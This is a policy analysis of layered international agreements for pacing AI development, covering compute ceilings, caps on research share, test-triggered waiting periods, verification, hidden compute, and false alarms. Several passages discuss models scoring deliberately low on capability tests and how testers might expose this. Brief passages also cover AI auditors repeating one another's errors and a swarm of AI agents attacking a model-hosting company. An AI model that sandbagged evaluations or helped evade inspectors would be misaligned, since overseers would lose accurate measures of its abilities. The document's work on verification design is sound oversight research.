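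How much this matters depends on how long the agreement lasts. A US slowdown might last only a year or so before China catches up, and Lifland and colleagues consider compute destruction less important then. A ten-year international agreement should include a ceiling on total compute from the start, because it would face the full dry tinder problem if it didn't limit the number of chips. Officials could also relax the limits in stages, which would spread out the jump if the agreement ended as planned but would not help after a theft or a sudden collapse.

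### The cost to safety research and customers

A cap on the research share does customers little harm at first, because they receive most of the freed compute, as in the example from Larsen and Dean. It harms them later by delaying better models.

A ceiling on total chips sacrifices much more. If the company's compute would have tripled in a year, a ban on new chips leaves its customers with a third of the service they would have had. It also limits safety research, some of which needs a great deal of compute. Plan A's growing stock of chips is dangerous, but it would also make possible large models with readable reasoning and the public's share of the gains.

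Safety research can undo part of the slowdown. In their model of compute minimums, Lifland and colleagues assumed that spending 25% of compute on safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on capabilities directly. The company's official capabilities share was also 5%, so the spillover doubled the effective compute for capabilities. With the exponent of 0.7 relating compute to research speed, capabilities research then goes about 1.6 times as fast as it would on the official share alone.

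The proposal is to start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it once the publication rules work. A minimum that low would do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. However, strict publication rules may lead a company to keep its best methods out of safety experiments, because it would have to publish the code. The results would then be less relevant to the models it sells.

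Gan offers a way to decide how much compute to take from customers and how much from capabilities research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability, but AI systems also stay longer at each level of danger and customers wait longer for better models. In Gan's model, if finishing the transition to advanced AI would greatly improve what customers receive, it is best to take compute only from customers. If the improvement would be below a certain threshold, it makes sense to take some from capabilities research too.

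When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving compute from customers to safety early on lowers the chance to 14%. The best rule tested that also slows capabilities research gives a chance within one percentage point of 14%. These results suggest that extra compute for safety is worth having even without a slowdown, but they don't measure what a long slowdown would add, because the model restricts delays.

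A waiting period burdens customers least, since the developer can sell a new model during the wait. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that no model be allowed to help build its successor until the public has used it for at least 90 days. Customers would get new models sooner, and outsiders could find faults before the model helped build the next one. But a company that thought a model too dangerous to release would have to either release it anyway or give up using it in capabilities research.

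## Does a second limit make evasion harder?

One argument for a layered agreement is that a developer who cheats has to evade two limits instead of one. If each attempt might fail, the developer should evade both less often than either alone. The argument relies on two assumptions that don't always hold: that a forbidden project breaks both limits, and that evading one doesn't make it easier to evade the other.

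### The calculation

Engineers call this approach defence in depth. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) borrows it from fields such as nuclear safety, where the US regulator wants multiple independent and redundant layers so that safety never depends on just one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten will fail together only once in ten billion cases.

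The following numbers are invented. Suppose a project breaks both limits, and its developer can evade the ceiling with probability 0.3 and the trigger with probability 0.4. If the two are independent, the developer evades both with probability

0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

Adding the trigger to the ceiling has cut the developer's chances from 30% to 12%.

Now suppose the developer might have undeclared compute, meaning chips that the inspectors don't know about. Work on those chips doesn't count towards the ceiling, and nobody tests the models trained there, so a single success defeats both limits. Let this succeed with probability 0.2, and keep the separate totals at 0.3 and 0.4. In the remaining 80% of cases the developer needs another way round each limit. Call the chances of finding one a for the ceiling and b for the trigger:

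0.3 = 0.2 + 0.8a, so a = 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125

0.4 = 0.2 + 0.8b, so b = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25

If these other methods are independent of each other, the chance of evading both limits is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.25 = 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.225

That is almost twice the first answer, although each limit on its own is as strong as before. If undeclared compute succeeds with probability u, the same steps give a probability of u + (0.3 − u)(0.4 − u) / (1 − u).

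| Chance that undeclared compute succeeds | Chance of evading both limits | Reduction compared with the ceiling alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 0.225 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | None |

In the last row, undeclared compute is the only way to evade the ceiling, so the trigger adds nothing.

The calculation also suggests spending money on countering undeclared compute rather than on better tests. Perfect tests, which would leave undeclared compute as the only way to evade the trigger, would lower the figure from 0.225 to 0.2. Halving the chance that undeclared compute succeeds, with a and b unchanged, would instead lower it to about 0.128.

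All of this applies only to projects that break both limits. A small, efficient project that stays under the ceiling has to evade only the trigger, and succeeds with probability 0.4 however strict the ceiling is. For such projects, the second limit extends the agreement's coverage but doesn't combine with the first to make evasion harder.

### Undeclared compute as a shared point of failure

Lifland argues, with medium confidence, that undeclared compute threatens almost any scheme for pacing AI. A developer can mislead auditors about what its visible chips are doing, or do forbidden work on chips the auditors cannot see.

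Even a waiting period, which doesn't mention compute, depends on knowing where the chips are. Inspectors have to confirm that the company isn't running the new model for internal research. They also have to check that it isn't bringing in research done by a model it officially runs for customers, or by a rival's model. These checks are of little use if the company has a hidden data centre.

Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a single cluster of a few chips to run. A small undeclared site could therefore break a waiting period long before it was big enough to break a ceiling on training runs. Such a site could run only a few research agents, so the violation would be minor, but a site large enough to break both limits would be a serious problem.

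### How large a project could a state hide?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state were actively concealing it. Even a site at the bottom of that range matters, because 10,000 H100s running at half their rated speed could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

Sales records give a rough upper bound. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. This bound is loose because most chips without a known owner are probably not in one secret building. Their lower figure is also uncertain, because it rests on a single study of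 satellite images and because intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Large projects leave other traces. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, although a state might be able to generate that much power covertly. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists several reasons why secret automated research might come to light. The developer might need customers to train a powerful model, foreign spies might find out, and leaks become more likely as more people know. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that the available detection methods together make it highly unlikely that a project spreading its training over many sites would stay secret for long.

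Automating AI research makes leaks a weaker safeguard, because a secret project can run with fewer people who might report it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can push the frontier of AI forward, few enough for inspectors to monitor. AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than people, but monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections.

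A covert project must also be fast enough to matter. According to a summary of Plan A by Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. The remaining 1% is still a large number of chips, about 200,000 out of 20.2 million.

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* has a branch in which a covert project holds about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are used for AI research. Open research as a whole therefore has about 200 times as much compute as the covert project. If research pace varies with compute^0.7, as the group estimates, the covert project would be about 41 times slower.

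That gap depends on what the agreement allows everyone else to do. If it cut open research compute tenfold, the covert project would be only about 8 times slower. If it stopped open research, any secret progress would put the cheater ahead. So tighter limits on declared work increase the reward for cheating. The covert project could also copy methods from the open ones, especially under Plan A's publication rules. The follow-up suggestions for *Plan A* include a version that mainly limits compute instead of algorithms, partly because it would be easier to enforce.

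Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. The published work suggests that a state could perhaps hide enough chips for a dangerous training run, but probably not enough to match developers working openly, unless the agreement severely held those developers back.

### How governments could lose control of the chips

Any estimate of u describes the world at the time of signing, and Barnett argues that the world is becoming harder to inspect. *The Closing Window* lists fifteen developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI. Some concern hardware, such as smuggling or new chip factories that nobody can track. Others weaken a training ceiling, involve creating dangerous models, or make an agreement politically harder to reach.

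Barnett also charts how these developments affect one another, which supports the case that they are not independent. Losing track of existing chips makes a failure of research restrictions more harmful. A state's refusal to accept foreign inspectors worsens every hardware problem and can directly cause research restrictions to fail. Refusal is quite plausible, because states may keep AI chips at sensitive military sites. They might also stockpile chips before an agreement begins. The START treaties are an encouraging precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

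A government that refused to admit inspectors could later let them in, but chips that have spread widely would be difficult to recover, and the training of a dangerous model is almost impossible to undo. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, so a developer that deleted its model couldn't prove to anyone else that it had done so. Once a model capable of automating research exists, inspectors have to worry about every small cluster that could run it.

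A duty triggered by tests of a finished model may start on time and still be too late to stop a copy from reaching a hidden site, where neither limit applies. Barnett doubts that tests can identify the dangerous level of capability in advance, and so recommends acting before there is clear evidence. Governments could track chips now, keep the chip industry concentrated in a few firms, and encourage small buyers to rent computing remotely. These measures would make the limits less likely to fail together, whichever ones an agreement later contained.

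### Where each limit covers a gap in the other

At declared sites the second limit is more useful, because it still applies when a model scores below its real ability on tests, whether the model recognises the tests or its developer arranged the low score. In the invented agreement described earlier, project B has a model that makes research 2.5 times as fast, but suppose the tests show only 1.3. B's developer avoids the 90-day wait and the cut in its research share, but it still cannot spend more than 20% of its compute on capabilities research. If it raised that share from 15% to 20%, research would run about 3.1 times as fast as before the new model. Without the cap, it could raise the share to 64%, the figure for the example company in Dean and Larsen's proposal, and research would run about 6.9 times as fast. The cap more than halves the speed of research in this case, though research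 still runs much faster than the agreement intended.

The trigger helps with the opposite failure, a project that needs very little compute. Scher, using Barnett's earlier study, notes that researchers developed about half the methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, and testing them at scale takes enough compute for inspectors to notice. If a new method does work, it eventually makes some model better at research, and testers can measure the improvement even if they never learn its source. This requires them to test that model, and under a filter they wouldn't if its training run was below the threshold.

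Inspectors can also compare the two measurements. Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to verify research restrictions includes testing models for capability gains that the declared work can't explain. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10^24 FLOP. Estimates of a year's software progress mostly fall between 2× and 9×, so inspectors would expect the model to perform like one trained with 2 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP using the previous year's methods. If it performs like one trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer probably failed to declare some compute or research.

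This is a crude check. If software had improved only 2×, the developer could have used 4.5 times the declared compute before the result fell outside the expected range. Deliberately low scores would also hide the discrepancy. Still, inspectors need both limits to make this comparison, and it can reveal undeclared compute that a developer uses to improve a public model.

### Openings that a second limit creates

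Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that researchers don't yet know much about how to combine verification methods in a way that strengthens weak points instead of creating new ones. Negotiators who combine two limits face the same difficulty.

The definitions used in the two limits can leave a gap between them. If the ceiling counts only training compute and the trigger applies only to new models, neither covers an old model that its developer runs for longer on each problem. Barnett notes that reasoning models can already become more capable when they run for longer. Negotiators could close this gap by requiring tests, at fixed intervals, of the system researchers actually use, with the same tools and the same time per problem.

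A developer may also move its work to the limit that inspectors watch less closely. This is likely if governments add a second limit without adding staff. Return to the invented figures, with undeclared compute still succeeding at 0.2, and suppose that dividing the inspectors between the limits raises the chance of evading the ceiling from 0.3 to 0.5 and the trigger from 0.4 to 0.6. The chance of evading both becomes

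0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.35

The governments would have done better to keep everyone on the ceiling, which a developer could then evade only 30% of the time.

Exceptions for safety research can create a second shared point of failure. Amodei's waiting period lets a developer use its new model for safety work immediately, and a cap on capabilities research exempts safety research. If an agreement has both rules, a developer can evade both by mislabelling capabilities research as safety research. Dean and Larsen's broad definition of capabilities work avoids much of this problem. The agreement could also let the new model do safety work during the wait but count that work towards the cap.

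An adjustable design has a shared point of failure built in, because a falsely low test score also raises the ceiling.

### When the second limit adds much, little or nothing

Two limits are likely to fail together if inspectors rely on the same evidence for both. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that read traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If inspectors check both the research share and the waiting period from the company's own job logs, one false log defeats both checks. If inspectors instead check the compute figures against power sensors, and outside testers examine the models, a company that cheats has to deceive two groups in different ways.

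At first, the checks on the two limits may be less independent than this suggests. Baker and colleagues say that developers could probably get round the chip features and monitoring devices until engineers have done much more work on them. Whistleblower and interview programmes need little preparation. An early agreement would therefore rely on the same employees to report violations of both limits.

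AI reviewers could introduce another weakness shared by both limits. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software security, reports that models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and that a model judging other models favours those similar to itself. Inspectors who used one family of models to sort the compute logs and grade the research tests might miss the same violation in both. Replacing the ceiling on runs with a limit on some other total wouldn't help much. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that figures such as total training FLOP, or the split between training and other use, provide too little information to stop covert development.

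How much the second limit adds also depends on who is cheating, and it differs for each of the three kinds of violator Scher considers.

| Possible violator | Likely way of cheating | What the second limit adds |
|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | Mislabelled jobs or misleading test scores at known sites | Much, if inspectors use separate evidence for each limit |
| Academics and small groups | Experiments too small for inspectors to find | Little, unless someone tests the resulting models |
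| State running a covert project | Undeclared chips | Nothing against the project itself |

A second limit is most likely to make evasion harder for established companies, because they have known buildings, large staffs and a general habit of obeying the law. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could start with the computing jobs that use the most compute and audit their purpose. A company that avoided running such large jobs would have to do its forbidden research on a smaller scale, and might still have to explain why its models kept improving.

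A legal ban may restrain small groups more than either limit would. Scher guesses that criminal penalties, if credibly enforced, would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

Money spent on the second limit would do more to counter a covert state project if it were spent on finding chips and encouraging whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher proposes similar rewards for people who reveal secret AI projects, along with asylum for them and their families.

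## What inspectors must check, and how much the second limit adds

A second limit adds to inspectors' work but usually doesn't double it. For both a compute ceiling and a waiting period, inspectors need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for, so one set of records can serve both. Most of the extra work is testing, which inspectors have to repeat whenever a developer builds a new model.

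### Five tasks

Lifland's best guess is that nearly every pacing proposal requires auditors to check the chips they can see and to look for hidden ones, while only some proposals require measuring capability. The table lists the tasks for two kinds of ceiling and for a waiting period that starts when a new model passes a threshold on a test.

| Task | Ceiling on run size | Cap on research share | Waiting period after a test | Cap and waiting period |
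|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find all the chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check what the chips are doing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate capabilities research from other work | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measure the ability of unreleased models | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Find out which models do internal research | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Number of tasks | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The waiting period needs the third task because Amodei's version lets the new model do safety work immediately. If the cap and the waiting period had nothing in common, an agreement with both would involve eight tasks. But they share three, so the combined list is the union of the two:

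3 + 5 − 3 = 5

Adding the waiting period to a cap therefore brings two new tasks. Adding a cap to an existing waiting period brings none.

The saving depends on which duty the trigger starts. If a high score leads only to more testing, the trigger requires just the fourth task, which the cap doesn't require, so the combined total is 3 + 1 = 4 tasks. Negotiators can also avoid testing by defining the wait by a model's age. Under the nine-month rule that Lifland and colleagues suggested, auditors would check when a model finished training and wouldn't need a score.

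When the two rules share a task, that task can also become harder, because inspectors have to meet the stricter rule's standard. A site with 1,000 H100 chips running at half their rated speed would need about 230 days to finish a run of 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors who enforced only a ceiling of that size could leave such a site until last, but if they also enforced a waiting period, they would have to check even small sites urgently.

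The inventory of chips is probably the largest of the shared tasks. Epoch AI has traced about 78% of the world's frontier AI chips to their owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that the buildings Epoch AI has identified hold only 15% of them. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so inspectors with official declarations and a right of entry should do better. New chips are easier to track. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, dominates the advanced packaging that these chips need, and only three companies make their high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and use that record for both limits.

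### Compute allocation disclosures, step by step

Larsen and Dean propose a way for companies to show how they use their chips, called verified compute allocation disclosures.

The company first logs every job, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. The entry for a research job also includes its code and data, any agents or further jobs it started, and the AI agent that started it, if there was one. When the company runs a model for its own staff, it records which model it ran and links that entry to the research jobs the model launched.

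Auditors could use this log to check both limits. They would add up the chip-hours to get the research share. To check a waiting period, they would follow the links from a research job back to the agent that started it and see whether that agent ran on a restricted model. Where customers have asked the company not to keep their data, the log records how much text the model processed but not the text itself, so an auditor can't read what the model was doing.

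In the second step, people and AI systems sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle, including spare machines, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. Auditors should check this figure too, since a company could hide research by reporting busy chips as idle.

The company would then publish the allocation, perhaps every two weeks, along with the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had classed as something other than capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

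If a fraction f of that compute is really capabilities research, the chance that at least one such project appears in the sample is about

1 − (1 − f)^30

The chance is 96% for f = 10% and 45% for f = 2%. The sample is therefore likely to expose large-scale mislabelling, if the auditor recognises a disguised project from its description.

Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish it through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that companies publish under the California law SB 53, and later move to financial filings. Executives might still lie, or staff might conspire without their knowledge. A company could also avoid the rule without explicit deception, by relying on outside compute for its research or by labeling research as something else.

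Larsen and Dean argue that this basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to evade it. They estimate that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even with those incentives. They based this estimate on their own analysis of possible attacks and defences, not on a trial inside a company. In the accompanying blog post, they say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

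The effect of a 6% error depends on what it is a percentage of. If it means six percentage points of a company's total compute, a company reporting the proposed cap of 15% might really be using 21%. Under the AI Futures Project's rule that pace varies with compute^0.7, its research would go (21/15)^0.7 = 1.27 times as fast as at 15%, which is still about 2.2 times slower than at the 64% in their example. If the error is 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be 15.9%, which would hardly matter. A cap can tolerate either error, and cautious negotiators could set the reported limit at 9% to make sure the true share doesn't exceed 15%.

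A waiting period leaves less room for error, because the restricted model is supposed to do no capabilities research. In a company with a million H100-equivalents, six percentage points is 60,000 chips, enough to run many research agents. Auditors of a waiting period should therefore focus more on which models are running than on the exact shares.

Companies have begun to publish some of this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI systems, and how well it oversees its agents. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor these figures.

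### What counts as capabilities research

The sorting step needs a definition that auditors can apply. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three aims for such a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially. The restriction should still do so if companies rename or rearrange their work to escape the definition. And experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how useful the activity is.

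Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three aims. But Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use their remaining compute for safety and for serving customers. Serving customers spreads power more widely and keeps outsiders informed about what models can do.

They say that, in doubtful cases, it is better to count harmless work as capabilities research than to miss work that speeds up AI. They add that auditors can mostly ignore activities that use very little compute, since misclassifying them hardly changes the total.

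The two hardest categories are narrow safety work and narrow product development. Suppose a safety team trains a model to notice when coding agents cheat on their tasks. The detector protects customers, but the company could also use it to remove cheating from its training data, which would improve its next coding model. Or suppose a product team teaches a model to process insurance claims. This does little for AI research unless the team finds a better way to train models on long office tasks and shares it with colleagues who work on the main model.

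In both examples, the job's purpose looks innocent, and the danger comes from where the results are used. An auditor who prefers overcounting would count the work unless the company could show that the results stay out of its general models. Westover and Sheffield acknowledge that this may be hard to judge, and suggest dropping one or both exceptions if auditors can't apply them.

Lifland and colleagues also expect this to be difficult, because regulators know less than the companies do and most research will probably mix safety with capabilities. They suggest, among other things, that auditors estimate how much a company would gain by using insights from its safety research in its best models. That seems even harder than sorting the jobs, because the auditor has to predict the value of an idea that nobody has yet tried at full scale.

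Rules also need to cover service to customers. An outside firm could pay to use a developer's model, generate training data with it and send the data back to the developer. The compute would look like ordinary customer traffic. Lifland and colleagues propose that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on data from their customers.

### Where the work multiplies

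Inspectors compile one inventory and audit each developer's records, but they have to test every new model. With n developers who each finish m new models a year, the yearly work is roughly

ceiling alone: I + nL

ceiling and trigger: I + nL + nmT

where I is the work of keeping the inventory, L is a year's audit of one developer's records and T is the work of testing one model. With 20 developers and a new model from each every month, inspectors would have 240 models to test.

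The tests themselves are cheap. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 per attempt on TasteVal. At that rate, five attempts at each of the eight tasks would cost about $11,300 per model, or $2.7 million a year for all 240 models.

Evaluators' time is harder to supply. Lifland and colleagues suggest two ways to catch a model that deliberately scores low. Testers could train the model further on AI research tasks to bring out hidden ability, and AI auditors could review all of the company's research for training meant to lower the scores. The second method needs access to the company's research records, so the union of tasks helps again.

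Measuring an acceleration takes longer than running a test. METR's study of Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks, based on Bot Mutiny's figures. Repeating it every quarter at 20 developers would take 2,200 person-weeks a year, or about 48 people working 46 weeks each. Governments could easily pay that many people, but finding them may be difficult, and their methods would keep going out of date. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

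AI can do some of the reading. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe METR's investigation of an attack by a swarm of AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million fragments of files. METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI to analyse them. It also had to ask OpenAI several times to raise the limit on its use of the models, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. An inspector who depends on a developer in this way isn't fully independent. METR's investigators also had doubts about whether the AI's account of what the other agents had done was true.

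An adjustable agreement adds still more work, because inspectors have to recalculate the ceiling after each test. The invented rule from earlier divides a research share of 20% by the measured research pace. The two ends of METR's range for Anthropic, 1.1 and 2.9, would give caps of 18.2% and 6.9%, so a technical disagreement about the difficulty of test questions could affect more than a tenth of the company's compute. In a parallel agreement, the same disagreement would affect only whether the trigger had fired.

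Auditors can also start checking compute sooner than capability. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that discussion of verification and auditing has got ahead of the science, because companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. A company's research share is this kind of claim. Research tests with published scores are getting closer to this, but nobody has settled which score is dangerous.

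### False alarms

Every additional check can also accuse an innocent developer. Suppose each check wrongly reports a violation 5% of the time and the errors are independent. A developer who passes through two checks faces a false alarm with probability

1 − 0.95² = 0.0975

If each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm across 20 developers is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, with one check per developer. With two checks per developer, it rises to 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%.

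| | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm for a given developer | 5% | 9.75% |
| At least one false alarm across 20 developers | 64% | 87% |
| Average number of false alarms | 1 | 2 |

Frequent checks make false alarms routine. If inspectors review the compute of 20 developers every two weeks, they make 520 checks a year and raise about 26 false alarms. Testing a new model from each developer every month adds 12 more false alarms a year.

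The second check still helps inspectors catch more violators. Suppose one of the 20 developers is breaking both rules and each check detects a real violation 80% of the time. Adding the second check raises the chance of catching the violator from 80% to 96%, but it also raises the average number of developers wrongly accused from 0.95 (19 × 0.05) to 1.85 (19 × 0.0975). The probability that a developer who sets off an alarm is guilty therefore falls from about 46% to 34%.

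When a check fails, inspectors should look at different evidence before accusing anyone. If this second look cleared nine out of ten false alarms, the rate per check would fall to 0.5%, and the chance of at least one false alarm across 40 checks would fall from 87% to 18%. Inspectors could instead open a case only when both checks fail. That would cut the chance of a false alarm to 0.25% per developer, but they would then ignore any developer that broke only one rule.

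These figures change if both checks use the same log. One faulty entry might then trigger both checks for the same developer, so inspectors would wrongly accuse fewer developers in total. Separate sources of evidence make evasion harder, but they also produce more false alarms, which inspectors have to plan for.

### Evaluators' access in late 2026

Lifland and colleagues describe several levels of access for auditors. At the lowest, auditors see only public information. At the second, they can question the company or have it run benchmarks. At the third, they can use company systems as an employee would, and at the fourth, they can work inside the company. The highest level lets them measure compute directly, for example with devices on the network cables. A capability test needs only the second level, but sorting research jobs probably needs the third.

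Some evaluators have now reached that level. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic says it relies on outsiders because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious people, and some, including details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

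Under this kind of arrangement, evaluators see the evidence and the public has to trust them. METR reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the acceleration, so that confidential information wouldn't help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. That may be enough for a domestic regulator who trusts METR, but a rival company deciding whether to slow down would have more reason to doubt the conclusions.

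Even with full access, inspectors and developers may disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If an international duty had depended on that threshold, METR and Anthropic could have disagreed about whether it applied, even with the same internal data.

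METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also found gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and have not verified the company's fixes, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026).

More auditors should be available soon. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before those standards exist. A layered agreement could use the same auditors if it also gave them access to the compute logs.

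### Between states that do not trust each other

Lifland and colleagues think that auditors inside the companies, backed by government enforcement, should be enough within one country. A treaty between rivals needs more than this, partly because the United States and China would have to agree on the auditors, whereas the American government can appoint auditors for American companies on its own. A state might also tamper with equipment in its data centres or with the supply of parts, which a company is unlikely to try. Company logs are weak evidence when the state that controls the company may have helped to write them.

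*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that doesn't require the two sides to trust any one chip. Devices on the network cables record the traffic between machines, and inspectors examine the recordings in a sealed room with no connection to the outside. Powerful chips rerun parts of the declared work. Much simpler devices, which are easier to secure, compare the results and control what information leaves the room.

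Secrecy is a larger obstacle to checking the trigger than to checking the ceiling. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, inspectors can already verify, or soon will be able to, how much compute a developer has and how it divides that compute between training and running models. Power meters and monitors on the connections between chips can provide some of this evidence without revealing what the chips are computing. But measuring a model's ability requires running the model, which may be a state's most valuable secret.

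The Board suggests two ways round this. In confidential computing, security features in the chip let one side supply the model and the other supply the test, using code that both have reviewed. Each learns only the final score. These protections may not withstand every attack a state could attempt. Rivals could instead jointly build and guard a neutral data centre and run the tests there.

Even a ceiling can require countries to reveal the location and size of their data centres, which can expose other strategic information. Technical preparation could also take years. The experts whose views the Board collected disagreed widely about verification hardware that would work between states. The most optimistic expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible. If a crisis came before the technology was ready, Lifland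 and colleagues think each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while, because inspectors could confirm a shutdown more easily than they could check what running chips were doing.

False alarms are also more dangerous between states. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical evidence. It recommends that the two sides test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and agree on a series of increasingly intrusive disclosures that ends with a finding of either technical error or deliberate cheating. An agreement with two limits needs a disclosure procedure for each. The one for the trigger will be harder to negotiate, because its last step may require a state to let its rival's inspectors examine an unreleased model.

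## Which limit governs when they disagree

A project may satisfy one limit and break the other, so the parties can end up in a dispute even when inspectors measure everything correctly. The agreement therefore needs a rule about which limit has legal priority. A separate question is which limit binds in practice, meaning the one a developer would reach first and so plans around. Someone also needs the authority to settle disagreements about the facts. Negotiators can answer one of these questions and leave the others open, and the hypothetical projects described earlier show what happens when they do.

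### Disputes over projects B, C and D

The hypothetical agreement caps training runs at 10^25 FLOP and a developer's research share at 20%. Once a model doubles the pace of research, its developer must wait 90 days before using the model for capabilities research, and may devote no more than 10% of the developer's compute to such research.

Project B's training run was 20% below the ceiling, but its model makes research 2.5 times as fast. B's developer might argue that it kept to the ceiling and so owes nothing more. This works only if the agreement treats the ceiling as a safe harbour, a condition that protects anyone who meets it from further duties. Otherwise the two limits don't conflict, since the developer can obey both by waiting and cutting its research share. The developer would do better to dispute the measurement, since it needs only one respectable method that puts the speedup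 below 2.

Project C raises the question of which limit should govern. Its run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP is three times the ceiling, but the model is narrow and makes research only 1.1 times as fast. The developer wants this small speedup to excuse the run. But when it asks for permission, it can offer only a forecast of the speedup or a test of the model a third of the way through training.

Project D stayed under the compute ceiling, but its developer refused testing. The dispute is over whether inspectors must show that the model meets the capability trigger or the developer must show that it doesn't.

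The limits can also conflict outright. The MIRI draft bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, but testers sometimes have to train a model further to bring out hidden abilities. If that training took 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a developer could not submit to the test without breaking the ceiling. The simplest solution is to exempt training that inspectors do themselves, as long as they don't give the developer the retrained model.

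### Which limit binds first

The legal text doesn't determine which limit a developer plans around. Suppose that a model needs a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP to double the pace of research with the methods available at signing, that the ceiling stays at 10^25 FLOP, and that software improves 6× a year.

| Years after signing | Run needed to meet the trigger (FLOP) | Ceiling divided by that run | Limit that binds first |
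|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^25 | 0.2 | Ceiling |
| 1 | 8.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 | Trigger |
| 2 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 7.2 | Trigger |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10^23 | 43 | Trigger |

For the first ln 5 / ln 6 ≈ 0.9 years, no legal run can produce a model that meets the trigger, so the ceiling is the only binding limit. If AI assistance doubled the pace of software progress, this period would shrink to about five months.

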